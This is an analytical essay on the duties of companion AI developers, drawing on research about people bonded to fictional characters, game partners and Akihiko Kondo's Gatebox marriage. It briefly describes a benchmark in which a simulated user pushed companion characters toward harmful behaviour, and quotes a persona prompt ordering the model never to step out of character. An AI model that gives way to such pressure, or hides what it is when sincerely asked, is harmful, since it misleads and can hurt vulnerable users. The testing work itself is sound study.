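# What companion AI developers owe their users: evidence from long-term bonds with fictional and virtual partners

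## Fictional partners, companion AI and what a developer controls

Companion AI is conversational software that companies sell for friendship, romance or emotional support, or that people regularly use for those purposes. Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion apps. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but it counts too when someone regularly talks to it as a friend or spouse. Some people have kept one companion for years, and some of them have then had the company close the service or change the companion so much that it no longer seemed the same. Whether the company owes them anything depends on both facts about these bonds and moral premises that can't be derived from those facts.

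People committed themselves to fictional partners, meaning characters from games, comics, songs or stories, before software could answer them convincingly. Someone who feels romantic or sexual attraction to such characters may call themselves fictosexual. Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, analysed 71 public forum discussions of these feelings and found that the people who had them did not confuse fiction with reality. One wrote of a character in a visual novel, "I know it's all fake and scripted", and in the same post begged for a miracle that would make her real. The researchers found the threads by searching in English for labels such as "fictosexual", so the sample leans toward people who had already looked for a name for their feelings.

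Psychologists class a lasting bond with a fictional partner as a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who cannot know the person in return. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also applies the term to companion AI, on the grounds that the software cannot genuinely reciprocate. The term fits companion AI less well, though. A singer has never heard of most of her fans, while a companion AI may store the user's name, job and latest family quarrel and may use all of them in its next reply.

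Comparing people who love comic-book characters with users of companion AI can help developers see which kinds of distress they might control. Distress found in both groups probably comes from the attachment itself, while distress found only among companion users suggests that something companies do is causing it. The groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison can suggest a cause but not prove one.

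### How many people use companion AI

Nobody has a good count, and the published figures range from under 2% of adults to 70%, mostly because the surveys ask different things.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, which charts the same survey. Three months later, an Elon University poll reported in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Within that group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely,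 and 9% had used one for romantic chat. The 20% amounts to about 5% of internet-using adults, roughly in line with the 4% in the Pew survey who used chatbots for companionship.

British figures diverge in the same way. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the government's AI Security Institute, summarises a survey of 2,028 people, 33% of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% of whom did so daily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a survey with the same sample size and results, and adds that 5% had used a product designed for companionship and 68% a general-purpose one. These must be shares of the people who reported such use, since 68% is more than 33%, so fewer than 2% of adults had used a dedicated companion product. Yet Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large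 Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 British adults had tried an AI companion. Their question covered any past use, not just the past year, and nearly a third of those who said yes had tried one only once or twice. Chatbot use was also unusually common in their online panel, at 92.7%, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey they cite. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites the highest figure for emotional support, from a global survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for this purpose.

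Company user counts do not show how many people have AI companions. Character.AI has 20 million monthly active users who spend an average of 80 minutes a day with its characters, according to its chief executive in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Not all of them want a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people often use the app for several purposes at once, including entertainment and curiosity. Counting app users also misses companions on other platforms. Among 467 people with AI companions in *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), 74.9% of the companions they named ran on general-purpose models and 19.7% on dedicated apps. If that sample is at all typical, a company that never set out to make companions may host more of them than the companies that did.

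In a study of ChatGPT message logs, summarised by United Nations University, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% involved games or role-play. A co-author, writing in the newsletter forklightning, contrasts these figures with the often-repeated claim that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI, which was based on posts in online forums. The logs are better evidence than the forum posts, but they count messages, not people. At more than 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 48 million. A reasonable guess is that about one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company. None of these sources shows how many of those adults have been committed to one companion for years.

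### How a companion produces a reply

Several separate parts produce the single character that the user meets. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes one such system, a talking toy for children. When the child speaks, the software converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It compares this with the embeddings of stored memories, takes the closest matches and drops any below a fixed similarity threshold. It then assembles a prompt from the remaining memories, a short profile of the user, the most recent messages and the new one. The model, the trained network that generates the companion's words, uses this prompt to produce a reply. The model retains nothing from earlier conversations, so it can draw on them only through what the software puts in the prompt.

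Once the child has been silent for a while, a slower job begins. The model goes back over the conversation, extracts facts worth keeping, merges them with older ones and revises the profile. The software also forgets. Each memory has a retention score

R = e^(−t/S),

where t is the number of days since the memory was last in use and S is its strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever a search retrieves it. When R falls below a cut-off, the memory goes. By this rule a fact that no search has ever retrieved scores about 0.05 after three days, while one that four searches have retrieved scores about 0.55 three days after the last of them. So a subject the user stops mentioning fades out of the companion, though nobody at the company decided that it should.

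Commercial companions add a persona, a named character with a stable manner and history, which is mostly text. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their tests in *CompanionSafe* with character cards that have three fields, one for the character's name, one for its identity and relationship to the user, and one for its temperament and way of speaking. Kindroid, a companion app, invites users to shape the personality, backstory and key memories. Instructions can also control what the character may admit. A prompt in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) presents the character card to the model as its long-term memory and tells it "Do NOT step out of character". That instruction could easily affect the answer when a user sincerely asks what they are talking to.

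The last component is the safety layer. Liao and colleagues trained a separate guard model that reads the dialogue and the newest reply, labels the reply safe or unsafe, and assigns unsafe replies to one of 13 categories, including manipulation and control. A platform (the company service that runs the model, stores the memory and sets the rules) can use this label to block or replace a reply. It can also change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message, when a conversation touches on emotional topics. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a partner would therefore get replies from a different model at the most intimate moments.

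An invented case shows what the model, persona instruction, memory and filter each contribute. Ruth has talked for two years with Captain Brandt, a retired ferry captain with a dry sense of humour. One night she writes that her interview is tomorrow and she can't sleep. Brandt teases her that she was just as bad before her driving test, which she passed, and orders her to put the kettle on. If the platform swaps the model, he may still mention the driving test, but in four paragraphs of sensible advice with weaker teasing. If it rewrites the persona instruction to make him more professional, he remembers the same facts but no longer sounds like the captain. If it wipes the memory, he sounds like himself but asks what interview she means. If it tightens the filter, Ruth may see a suggestion to contact a counsellor instead of his usual reply. The name and picture stay the same throughout, but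 in any of these cases Ruth may decide that this is no longer Brandt, a judgement that researchers call identity discontinuity.

The underlying model has a measurable effect on how a character behaves. Liao and colleagues tested ten models in the same 1,300 settings, each with its own character card, while a second model played a user who pressed for harmful behaviour. In seven-turn conversations, the character gave way in 5.39% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.91% with Qwen3-32B. Because the simulated user applied this pressure, the rates can't be used to estimate what happens in ordinary use, but the cards were identical, so the difference comes from the models. Memory is also separable from character. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a system that simulates historical figures, in which a reset erases the conversations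 but leaves the figure's biography intact.

Companies change these parts in the normal course of business. In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it would make greater use of other firms' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison, 2024). Replika says its product combines its own models, third-party models and scripted dialogue. Replika users can read and add to one layer of the companion's memory, but they cannot see a deeper layer that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history.

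### Who can end or change the partner

A character from a song or a comic does not depend on any one product. In *Japan's Emerging Emotional Tech*, a 2019 article in Anthropology News, Daniel White and Patrick Galbraith describe the writer Tōru Honda, who calls a "two-dimensional" character his wife and points out that she exists in many versions and that many other people love her too. If her publisher dropped her, the books people already own would stay the same. A character in an offline game also stays the same, but only until the hardware fails, because the maker cannot change the script remotely.

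Gatebox, a Japanese device that projects a small animated character inside a glass capsule, falls between fictional partners and companion AI. White and Galbraith give its price as 150,000 yen, about $1,300, plus a monthly "cohabitation fee" of 1,500 yen, so buyers owned the device but kept paying for the character. Akihiko Kondo, who married the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, could no longer talk with her through Gatebox after the service ended, but her songs were unaffected.

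A hosted companion exists only while a company runs it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues observe that its continuity depends on technical stability and corporate decisions, and that changes come without the user's consent. They call any event that disrupts an existing connection with a companion "discontinuation", whether the cause is a shutdown, an update, a new restriction or the user's own choice. A change to a companion can leave its user with what grief psychologists call ambiguous loss, which is grief for someone who is neither clearly gone nor clearly present. The old version may even return, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI brought it back after users protested in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

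Developers have alternatives to hosting a companion, though. Gupta and Hsu's toy runs entirely offline on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, so it doesn't need a server, but it performed only about as well as GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Psycheros' *User Guide* describes an open-source companion that runs on the user's own PC but usually calls an outside provider for the model. Its owner keeps the persona and the memories but can still lose the companion's way of talking if the provider retires that model. A developer can therefore fairly say that continuity takes money or makes the companion talk less well, but not that it is impossible.

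### Four questions about what a developer owes

Continuity concerns whether a company must keep a companion available, and what it must do for users if it stops. Updates raise the question of when a company may change the model, persona, memory or filters of a companion with which a user has already bonded, and what it must tell the user. Dependence means reliance that a user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other things the user values. The question is how far a company must avoid causing dependence and help users who are already dependent. Honesty concerns whether the companion and its maker truthfully describe what the companion is, what it can feel or remember, and how long it will last.

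Saying that a developer "should" do something can mean that it is a legal duty, a moral duty or good practice. A court or regulator can enforce a legal duty. A moral duty binds whether or not any law does, and a company that breaks it wrongs someone. Good practice is worth following, but a company that skips it wrongs nobody. Giving sixty days' warning before a shutdown could be any of these, and the evidence that users would welcome the warning does not show which.

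Users' grief does not by itself show that anyone wronged them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who felt broken after deleting his companion himself, because she was taking up the time and attention he owed his family. No company caused his loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also call Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat much needed, while recording that some users experienced it as "absolute hell". If grief alone created a duty to preserve the companion, that ban would have been wrong, which is plainly not their view.

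An argument that developers owe users a duty because users grieve needs a further premise. One candidate is that a company which invites people to rely on a companion, and earns money from their reliance, must take reasonable care in how it withdraws the companion. Someone could accept every report of grief and still reject this premise, perhaps because the users agreed to terms that allowed for closure. For someone who accepts it, the findings on grief matter because they show how much is at stake and what sort of care might help. A lack of grief would not show that a company had met its duties either, since a company whose companion claimed to feel a love it could not feel might have deceived its users even if none of them ever minded.

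## Fieldwork and interviews with people committed to fictional characters

Romance games first appeared in Japan in the early 1980s, so researchers have had decades to study people who love scripted characters. These bonds can last for years, though the characters can respond only to what the scriptwriter foresaw.

Most of the research concerns two kinds of game. In bishōjo ("beautiful girl") games, the player, usually a man, courts drawn female characters, mostly by reading long stretches of text and occasionally choosing what to say or do. Otome games are romance games for women in which the player courts male characters.

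### The studies and the people in them

In *The Ethics of Affect*, the anthropologist Patrick Galbraith (2021) reports on fieldwork he began in 2014 in Akihabara, a Tokyo district where a single shop may give a whole floor to bishōjo games. He studied people who make, play and criticise adult games, some of which depict sexual violence or characters who look very young. He went round the shops with players, visited production offices and attended club nights where men danced with their "wives", body pillows printed with a favourite character. Fieldwork like this can reveal things people might not report in a questionnaire, but it can't show how common they are.

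In *Love for a handsome man requires a lot of friends*, Giard (2024) studies women who play otome games in Japan. She began in 2016 and spent four years observing play and questioning the main game makers and about a dozen players. She also draws on fifty interviews, though some were with scriptwriters, producers and marketing managers.

Karhulahti and Välisalo studied only written messages, 1,667 of them from 71 discussions on 28 forums between 2009 and 2018. Many of the writers did not love a character themselves. People who described such feelings of their own wrote 23% of the comments on general discussion forums and 54% to 68% on forums for fans, hobbies, mental health and asexuality. During peer review, the researchers read 24 newer discussions and found no new themes, so they probably hadn't missed any common ones.

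The newest studies come mainly from China, where otome games run mostly on phones and companies keep adding chapters and events. Gao, Guo and You (2025), in *Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games*, interviewed 25 women between March and July 2023. All had played for at least six months, and the researchers chose them mainly because they had written popular posts about the games. In *Transforming Digital Romance*, a study led from Clemson University in the United States, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed another 25 Chinese women between June and November 2025 about what they did with their love for a character after closing the game. Zhao and Bowman (2026), in *He will always love me*, covered more players in less depth, sorting written answers from 293 Chinese players into themes. Zhang and Vlachokyriakos (2025), in *Beyond the Screen*, interviewed only six players, but they lived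 in five countries and two were men.

### Knowing the partner is fictional

Almost everyone these researchers quote knew that the partner was fictional. Karhulahti and Välisalo found that this knowledge could hurt. One forum writer called it "agonizing" to know that a character did not exist, but didn't want to let go of him. Karhulahti and Välisalo use "fictophilia" to mean a strong and lasting love or desire for a fictional character, and they call this conflict the fictophilic paradox. The person knows that the character isn't real in the way other people are, has real feelings for the character anyway, and is distressed or embarrassed by the mismatch. The researchers contrast this with erotomania, a disorder in which someone believes in a mutual relationship that does not exist. The forum writers often wished for a mutual relationship but didn't believe they had one.

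Not everyone feels the discomfort. Galbraith once asked a man he was shopping with whether the cover of a game, which showed a sexual assault on a train, was "real". The man found the question odd. He said that the box was real and that men do grope women on real trains, but that the young woman on the cover was a cartoon, which was what he wanted. Galbraith argues that players who keep drawing this line between fiction and life are practising a kind of ethics that discourages harm to real people. It is much harder to establish that this discourages harm than that players know what is fictional, because a fieldworker sees only part of anyone's life.

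The women Gao and colleagues interviewed described the bond in different ways. Some called it genuine love, and one who had never dated saw no significant difference between her relationship and other people's. Others stressed that the man was virtual but said this didn't matter to them. One woman's romance had become, over the years, more like the support of a relative or an old friend. Gao and colleagues quote nobody who thought the man existed, and even the players who spoke of genuine love seem to have meant that their feelings, time and money were real.

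The most common theme in Zhao and Bowman's survey was "authentic romance", in which players described the character as a responsive partner who gives affection and support. Their remarks about how the game works rarely overlapped with their remarks about feelings. People who love a novel don't usually mention its binding either, so this doesn't necessarily mean that players had forgotten it was a game.

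The clearest reports of confusion involve real people. Many of the women in the Clemson interviews had hired another woman to play the character, either by text message or in costume for a day. One of them knew she was paying a performer but still wanted the performer to belong to her and be good only to her. Another, who worked as a performer, had a brief real relationship with a client and came to think that both of them had been too deep in character. Both women had trouble telling where the character stopped and the person playing him began, though neither thought he existed. That confusion could only arise once someone was answering for him.

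### How people keep the bond going

A fictional character can't answer, so the person who loves him has to keep the relationship going mostly on their own. The forum writers in Karhulahti and Välisalo's study daydreamed, drew, wrote stories and bought plush dolls and keychains, and one got a tattoo of a quotation from the character. Another fell in love with a heroine of the novelist C. J. Cherryh, then with Cherryh herself, and wrote her a letter. Cherryh's friendly reply ended the crush, which the forum writer thought was probably because it made clear that Cherryh was a separate person.

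Phone games put the work of maintaining a relationship on a schedule. One of Gao and colleagues' players said she had to log in every day to keep "our communication" alive. Another bought dolls of her partner and the perfumes he endorsed, and a third edited videos of him, which made her replay old scenes and notice details she had missed. Of the 25 women, 22 described scenes from the game in the first person, as things that had happened to them rather than to the heroine they controlled.

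The same routine can weaken the feeling. Twenty of the 25 players had taken a break or switched to another game, for reasons such as slow updates or getting stuck. Daily tasks turned into chores, and heavy spending reminded some players that the man they loved was a product. Their reactions to the company's decisions are particularly relevant to companion AI. One woman said her feelings for her partner survived a gap in updates because the operators controlled the updates and he did not. Another felt sudden fatigue when an update changed the character and reduced his appearances. So a player can forgive the character for the company's decisions as long as he stays the same, but this may get harder when the company changes him.

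Some players want more than the script can give them. One woman told Zhang and colleagues that everyone's experience of the game is basically the same because the program sets it. She and others paid for text roleplay, in which a hired writer answers messages as the character, at any hour and sometimes for months. Clients set high standards, and one roleplayer said she restudied the storyline, wrote a profile explaining how she understood the character, and began only when the client was fully satisfied with it. A companion AI works from much the same material, but a model writes the replies. Other players hired a performer in costume for a date of six to eight hours, with meals, a film and holding hands. Many clients wanted only women performers because they felt safer with them and thought a woman would understand them better.

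Players who compared the hired writers with chatbots preferred the writers. One said that an AI interface always felt "cold and distant", and another said that an AI can't order her a takeaway or watch a video with her. This is weak evidence of what people in general would choose, because the researchers recruited partly through hashtags for commissioned roleplay, and 24 of the 25 women had already paid a human performer.

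### Sharing a partner with other fans

A fictional character can have thousands of partners at once, and fans deal with this in different ways. Chika, a 29-year-old player in Tokyo, explained these to Giard. "Opponents of sharing" believe that the character belongs to them alone. They block rivals on social media, and some skip fan events to avoid meeting them. Other players greet the character's other partners as sisters. According to Giard, most prefer a compromise in which each woman's version of the character is a separate individual. Chika compared it to a group of friends who all buy poodles and each go home with a different dog.

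The idea that each fan has a personal version of a character allows several people to marry the same one. In June 2017, about twenty women went to a rented chapel in Tokyo to marry a game character, represented by a life-size cardboard cut-out in a tuxedo. Each paid 7,000 yen for less than a minute beside him, enough time for the other brides to take two photographs of her. A private wedding cost 100,000 yen. The idea of a personal version doesn't always prevent conflict between fans. When Akihiko Kondo said he was marrying only the Hatsune Miku of his own home, other fans still accused him of taking theirs.

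Companies design their games and merchandise so that players need friends. Giard found that a player of a game called Wolf Toxic could spend seven minutes a day exchanging greetings with fifty friends. This earned her money for clothes, which raised her scores. She needed 30,000 "elegance points" to read the ordinary ending and 40,000 for the more romantic one, and could hardly earn that many alone. Outside the game, companies sell badges and figures in sealed packets, so buyers who get the wrong man have to find someone to swap with. A marketing manager at Cybird, a large otome game company, openly told Giard that the frustration of getting the same item again drives further purchases. But Giard also thinks that players benefit from these friendships, because nobody else will recognise their relationships with the characters. Without friends to witness it, she writes, such a relationship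 would be "a shameful and solitary passion".

Commitment to a fictional character can make it harder to have a human partner. One forum writer in Karhulahti and Välisalo's study had several fictosexual friends who disagreed about whether they would date anyone besides the character. Some would have considered it cheating, while others had both a fictional partner and a human one.

### LovePlus, a relationship without an ending

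LovePlus, which the Japanese company Konami released for the Nintendo DS handheld console in September 2009, continues after the girl agrees to a relationship, the point where most dating games end. Its slogan promised love 365 days a year, according to Siliconera's *Experience Virtual Love 24/7 With Love Plus*. Japan Media Arts Festival's *13th Entertainment Division Jury Selections* describes the game as so open-ended that the joy of the relationship can last "forever".

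The player controls a boy who has just changed schools and meets three girls, Rinko, Manaka and Nene. Galbraith explains in *Bishōjo Games* that the first part works like other dating games, with the player choosing actions and lines until one of the girls falls for him. The game then switches to "lover mode", which has no story to complete and follows the real time and season. The player earns points, spends them on asking his girlfriend out and sets the date for a particular day and hour. She rings and texts him during the day and sometimes wants affection at an awkward moment. He gives it by touching the screen with a stylus at the speed and in the pattern she prefers. Her hair, clothes and personality shift towards his tastes. In a later version, which Kotaku reviewed, he could raise his scores once a day and take her out at weekends and on holidays.

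These demands were part of the appeal. In Metropolis' *Loveplus* (2010), Taisuke Endo, a player devoted to Rinko, praised the game for including even the things that annoy a man about a real girlfriend. Players took their consoles on dates, sprayed them with perfume and insisted on paying for two at resort hotels. They could also link two consoles so that their girlfriends talked to each other, often about them, while the men listened and could not influence the conversation. Galbraith was sure nobody was confused about what was real, and thought showing the relationship to other people made it stronger. When a man known as SAL9000 married his LovePlus girlfriend in a ceremony streamed online in 2009, some commentators took it as proof that players could no longer tell fantasy from reality. Endo, unlike Galbraith, thought people who made such a show of the relationship weren't serious about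 the game.

Some LovePlus players stayed with their virtual girlfriends for years. Time photographed a 48-year-old who had been with Manaka for five years and spent many of his evenings alone in his flat talking to her. HuffPost reported that three versions of the game together sold more than 600,000 copies, and that the relationship ends only when the player decides to end it. One player, Kozaki, told an interviewer that he couldn't accept two copies of his girlfriend existing at once, so when he transferred his saved data to a new version, he asked a friend to delete the old copy. He does not seem to have worried about whether she was still the same girlfriend afterwards, presumably because he had chosen the move and it kept her script and his history with her intact.

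Konami eventually stopped issuing updates for the DS version, and Time found that some players then gave up the game. Perhaps they were bored or felt that the company had abandoned their virtual girlfriend. The girlfriend on their consoles stayed the same without updates, so quitting was their choice.

### Are they lonely?

In *Yearning for Love*, Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi report an online survey of women who played Mystic Messenger, an otome game that imitates a chat app and unfolds in real time over eleven days. Women with more romantic loneliness, the feeling of lacking love and intimacy, tended to love the game's characters slightly less. The correlation was weak, but it would be positive if loneliness drove people to fictional partners. The lonelier women were also less willing to spend money on the game.

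This weak negative correlation fits some earlier research. Among the studies Buhleier and colleagues review, one found that less lonely Chinese students formed stronger romantic attachments to media figures, and several others found no sign that people use such figures to make up for missing relationships. But another found stronger attachments among people who were not dating or were unhappy with their partner. A survey at a single moment also can't rule out that some women had been lonely and felt better after finding a character, which would produce the same correlation. The survey does count against the idea that the loneliest players are the most in love.

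The interviews also give mixed evidence on whether loneliness explains these attachments. Of Gao and colleagues' 25 women, 23 were single, but 16 had been in a relationship before. Most of the women had started playing out of curiosity, because they liked the artwork or because someone they knew recommended the game. Three of Zhang and Vlachokyriakos's six players were married or in a long-term relationship, and some of Karhulahti and Välisalo's forum writers had spouses and children. Yet loneliness does explain some cases. One woman in the Clemson study had felt low for a whole term and had no friends she could talk to all the time, so she paid for roleplay for three or four months and said it "nourished" her.

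Tōru Honda, a writer who calls a "two-dimensional" character his wife, gave a different explanation in his 2005 book *Denpa otoko*. He argued that Japan had turned romance into a market where men had to spend money to be loved, and that men who lost out could find a purer love with characters. He did not think these men had a problem that a human girlfriend would fix. Giard (2025), in *New Book : Artificial Love in Japan*, also points to the economy, drawing on eight years of research to link the growth of an "illusory love market" to a recession that has made it difficult for many people to start a family. But Honda's alternative is also expensive. Giard's otome players often spent 8,000 yen on their scores during a single two-week event, and an exceptional outfit for the player's character could cost 100,000 yen.

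### Stigma, harm and help

Some of the distress comes from other people. The forum writers in Karhulahti and Välisalo's study were often too embarrassed to talk to anyone they knew, and asked strangers whether they were normal or mentally ill. A spokeswoman for Cybird said that until about 2017, Japanese women bought privacy filters for their phones so that nobody on the train could see them playing. A Japanese politician said in 2018 that single women would end up in nursing homes paid for by other people's children. The players Giard studied responded to such contempt with jokes and large bags covered in badges, and many now carry the bags openly once they get near the shops.

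Other distress would remain even without the stigma. One forum writer had loved a character from a comedy cartoon for years, couldn't concentrate at school and said the love put extreme stress on a relationship. Another had a kind boyfriend but felt nothing when she kissed him. Karhulahti and Välisalo still see no reason to treat such love as a disorder. That seems right as a general rule, since plenty of people in these studies were content, but it is little help to someone who wants to stop loving a character and can't.

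Researchers disagree about whether fictional partners spoil people for human ones. A Chinese study of 636 otome players, described in RADII's *Scientists Against Dating Sims Becomes Public Controversy*, found that players with more intense virtual relationships tended to have more unrealistic hopes for real ones. Players objected strongly when a popular science outlet publicised it. In the Clemson interviews, seven women said, in effect, that they could no longer put up with ordinary men. But 19 of the 25 women Gao and colleagues interviewed said the games had a limited, positive influence on their love lives, and the other six reported no significant effect. The difference may come from recruitment. Gao and colleagues chose women who posted enthusiastically about the games, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly found women who had paid for dates with a character. One woman in Zhang's study,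 who was divorced and still hurt by it, said that only commissions could give her a perfect relationship, though her disappointment with men seems to have come first.

Several players credited a character or other fans with helping them through depression. One woman with severe depression told Gao and colleagues that her partner's presence in the game had significantly eased it. A married player in China told Zhang and Vlachokyriakos that she had hardly left the house until she began going to fan events, where a stranger called her cute and her whole mood changed. Neither account can show that the game caused the recovery, and in the second case it may have been the people she met who helped.

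### What carries over to companion AI

None of these studies used a random sample of people who love fictional characters. People often post on a forum because something is bothering them, so Karhulahti and Välisalo's threads probably overstate distress, while Gao and colleagues' choice of popular posters probably overstates contentment. The Chinese researchers interviewed each woman only once, so their findings about bonds lasting several years rely on the women's memories. Culture also matters, since a woman who loves a character may have less need for friends who will vouch for the relationship if politicians in her country don't criticize her for being single.

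People can love a partner they know is fictional, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to companion AI. An AI that remembers a user's day gives that user more grounds for attachment than a cartoon character does, so developers shouldn't expect a notice saying "this is an AI" to prevent love or grief. They may still owe users the notice out of honesty.

Users of companion AI may not be as clear about what they are dealing with as people committed to fictional characters are. LovePlus players knew that a writer had composed Rinko's lines for everyone who bought the game. When an AI companion tells a user that it missed her, no one wrote that sentence in advance, and it may mention something she told it yesterday. She can know that it is software and still be wrong about whether it feels anything or will remember her next month. The research on fictional characters hardly addresses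 these mistakes, because the characters' makers had no need to tell players what a character felt outside the story.

Companion AI users can get only some of the comfort that fans get from sharing a character. A fan whose favourite game closes can still find other people who love the same man and own the same scenes. Users of the same companion app can console each other, but each has lost a different companion, with a history nobody else knows. Buhleier and colleagues' result on loneliness doesn't settle anything about companion AI either, because Mystic Messenger gives every player the same prewritten replies, while a lonely person can talk to an AI companion about whatever is making them lonely.

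Paid text roleplay is the closest thing in this research to companion AI, because the partner adapts to the client and is there every day. Its players also reported some of the strongest signs of dependence. One woman called these practices her only "antidepressant" and said she would rather go without food than without roleplay. Another could recover from the end of one arrangement only by quickly finding a new roleplayer. Some clients of costumed dates cried when the day was over, and one felt sad and empty for a day or two afterwards and wanted the next date as soon as possible. These were a few women from a group of 25, and they were attached to a human performer as well as to a character, so the results can't show how often companion AI causes dependence. But some women on the costumed dates were distressed at the end even though they knew in the morning that the character would be gone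 by night.

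## A man married to Hatsune Miku and the end of the Gatebox service

Akihiko Kondo, a school administrator in Tokyo, had loved the virtual singer Hatsune Miku for about ten years before he could talk to her through a Gatebox device. He talked to her this way for two years, until the device's maker ended the service. He loved her before, during and after those two years, so his case gives some idea of what the device added to the bond and what he lost when the service ended.

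### Ten years before the device

Kondo had been unhappy around women since his teens. An Agence France-Presse story in Taipei Times (2018) reported that girls called him an "otaku" and told him to drop dead, and that a woman at a later workplace bullied him until he had a breakdown. "Otaku" means a devoted fan of comics, animation and games, and can be an insult. He was on sick leave with depression in about 2008 when he came across Miku's songs. Miku is the mascot of a singing program that the Sapporo company Crypton Future Media released in 2007. Users supply a tune and words, and the program sings them in her synthetic voice.

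Finimize quotes Kondo telling The Mainichi, a Japanese newspaper, that he stayed in his room all day watching videos of Miku. He credits her with getting him back to work. In Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), a first-person account, he adds that he joined online fan communities and no longer felt alone. Other fans, and time away from the colleague who had bullied him, may therefore also have helped him recover.

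Before Miku, Kondo had fallen in love with an anime character at the age of 11. His attachment to Miku was already ten years old when he bought the Gatebox, so the device can't have caused it, but it seems to have led to the marriage. He had been unsure about marrying her, and living with a version of her that could talk convinced him.

### What the company sold

Gatebox's chief executive wanted to build a machine that would give its owner the best possible "welcome home", and he particularly wanted Miku to appear in it. TechWave (2017) reported that the first 300 units had sold out and that units in a second batch would cost 298,000 yen each before tax. The first batch featured the company's own character, Azuma Hikari. Miku was the first character in a new series called "Living with", and Mikufan gave her release date as 9 March 2018. Kondo began living with her that month.

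The Gatebox ran a simple program that could exchange greetings and switch the lights on and off, and it sometimes crashed, according to *Beyond Dimensions*, Jozuka's (2018) report for CNN. In Kondo's flat it woke him, saw him off to work, turned on the lights when he messaged that he was coming home, and told him when to go to bed. Jozuka observed that it had no desires of its own and that Kondo completely controlled the romantic story. When he proposed, the virtual Miku asked him to cherish her. He told Jozuka that he knew the reply was programmed but was still very happy.

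Gatebox's advertising promised companionship as well as voice control of the lights. In a promotional film described by Fortune (2016), Hikari texts a young man during the day, urging him to "Come home early", and at bedtime he tells her how good it feels to have someone waiting for him. White and Galbraith reported in Anthropology News that the company's website described her as an "ideal bride" who grows through communication with her owner. The later model came with the monthly "cohabitation fee". It went into mass production in 2018 at about half the original price, according to Kotaku (2018). Kondo had the earlier, more expensive model, and it isn't clear that he ever paid the fee.

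The company also issued more than 3,700 certificates for "cross-dimension" marriages, which had no legal force. Air Mail says they went to purchasers of the device. But Jozuka describes people registering with their favourite anime characters, and Gatebox offered very few characters, so many certificate holders probably never owned a Gatebox. The certificates appealed to several thousand people, but the figure doesn't show how many of them had a partner the company could switch off.

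### The wedding and the reasons for it

Kondo held the ceremony in Tokyo in November 2018 and spent 2 million yen on it. A cat-sized stuffed Miku stood in for the bride, with a bouquet of leeks, the vegetable fans associate with her. Osmond (2019), in *BBC Reports About Otaku Marrying Anime Characters*, explains that there were 39 guests because the number can be read as "Miku" in Japanese. Kondo's mother and sister refused to come.

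His account of his motives has changed slightly over the years. In 2019 he told the BBC that he held the wedding to prove his love and to support other fans who fall for characters. In 2022 he told The Mainichi that he held it because he thought he could be with her forever. In November 2024 he wrote on X that he likes to try things that make people uncomfortable but aren't illegal. His examples were the wedding, studying at university while working for a local government, and trying to take his life-size Miku doll to Tokyo Disneyland.

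Automaton's *Guy who married Hatsune Miku gives deeper insight* (2024) first presented these posts as an admission that he had not married for love, and some readers were disappointed in him. Four days later, the site changed the headline and opening to reflect what he had written. In the site's translation, he doesn't deny that he loved her. He says he also wanted to test a boundary, in addition to the motives he had already given. One of those earlier motives, supporting other fans, was partly political from the start.

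The wedding is therefore a poor measure of how strongly Kondo felt, since he might have held it partly to make a point. The years before and after it are better evidence, because few people would keep up a private routine with a doll for years only to test whether the marriage was legal. However, nearly everything known about that routine comes from Kondo himself.

### Two dates and a free replacement

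In December 2019 Gatebox announced that it would end service for its limited-production model, the GTBX-1. SoraNews24 reported that every unit would stop working at noon on 31 March 2020. The company said its improvements were incompatible with the old hardware. Because the owners were not at fault, they could exchange their devices for newer ones free of charge until 31 May. SoraNews24 took this as good news and expected the owners' virtual wives to be "reincarnated" in the new machine.

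Air Mail gave a different account in April 2020, reporting that Kondo would lose Miku at the end of May, when the company would replace her with Hikari. According to Latin Times, the Mainichi gave the date as March and said the limited-production models had run their course.

The service almost certainly ended in March. According to a New York Times passage reproduced in The Western Journal, Kondo said goodbye to Miku on the last day, left for work, and came home to find the words "network error" where she had been. That fits a shutdown at noon. The 31st of March 2020 was also a Tuesday, while the 31st of May was a Sunday, when a school administrator would not normally go to work. Air Mail seems to have mistaken the deadline for exchanging the device for the end of the service. It also wrongly credits Gatebox with creating Miku, which obscures why the exchange didn't help him.

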